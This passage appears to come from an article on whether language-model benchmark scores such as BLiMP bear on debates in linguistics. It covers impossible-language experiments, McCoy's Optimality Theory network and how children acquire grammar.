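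People may not meet the standard either. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned real rules of Italian and rules that no human language has. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language, depended on the kind of rule, and Bolhuis and colleagues cite this as evidence that the brain treats the two kinds differently. Futrell and Mahowald cite the same experiment because the participants learned the impossible rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones. Adults who already speak a language may not learn as infants do, but no researcher could ethically raise a child on an impossible language to find out.

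Kallini and Christopher Potts suggest using these experiments to find out which features of a learner make human-like languages easier to learn. One candidate is a preference for word orders that keep related words close together. English speakers say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box", which puts "brown", the more informative word about the box, next to "box". Models trained to predict the next word also learn such patterns more easily, and many of the altered languages were hard because they separated related words.

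Current models have perfect access to long stretches of earlier text, which people do not. Kallini and Potts therefore propose limiting the models' memory to see whether the gap between possible and impossible languages grows. This would test a specific explanation of why languages keep related words together, which a single comparison of scores does not do.

### One score, several theories

A perfect score on BLiMP would be consistent with generative linguistics, construction grammar and most other theories, because the benchmark consists mainly of sentences whose acceptability linguists agree about. The theories differ in how they explain why "Many girls insulted herself" is unacceptable, but a minimal pair tests only whether a model prefers the acceptable version. Rawski and Heinz add that the tests depend on linguistics. Linguists discovered islands and binding, wrote the templates and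 supplied the labels, so it would be odd to conclude from a good score that their work was mistaken.

Thomas McCoy, who led the work on HANS, argues that a neural network can embody a generative theory. He and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages whose syllables followed the principles of Optimality Theory, a generative account of sound patterns. After this training, the network could learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while ordinary networks needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but it needed far more examples of them.

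McCoy concludes that the success of language models does not favour usage-based theories over generative ones. Futrell and Mahowald agree that a model could turn out to have learned the structures that generative linguists describe, which they say would be a striking victory for those linguists. But they think the models' success already supports the usage-based side. In the 1980s, researchers who thought that people learn language from patterns of use could not show that such learning would work on a large scale, and now there is a system that does it. This is a fair argument that the approach can work, but it leaves open whether children learn that way.

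Scores are most useful against claims that some kind of learner cannot learn a particular thing. In 2015, Martin Everaert and colleagues, including Chomsky, wrote that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without some built-in structure. A model with no built-in grammar that reliably scored the grammatical sentence higher in such pairs would refute this claim, no matter how much text it was trained on. It would refute the claim that a child needs an innate grammar to learn the difference only if it learned from the kind and amount of input a child gets.

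A high benchmark score would not show how children learn language. Lidz and Howitt point out that infants grasp the relation between a verb and its nearby subject and object at about 15 or 16 months, and the longer-distance relation in questions such as "What did the dog chase?" a few months later. In explicit models of acquisition, this order arises because a learner needs the first kind of knowledge to recognise the second. A score at the end of training cannot test that explanation. Researchers would have to save a model at many points during training and check whether it learns the two relations in the same order and for the same reason.
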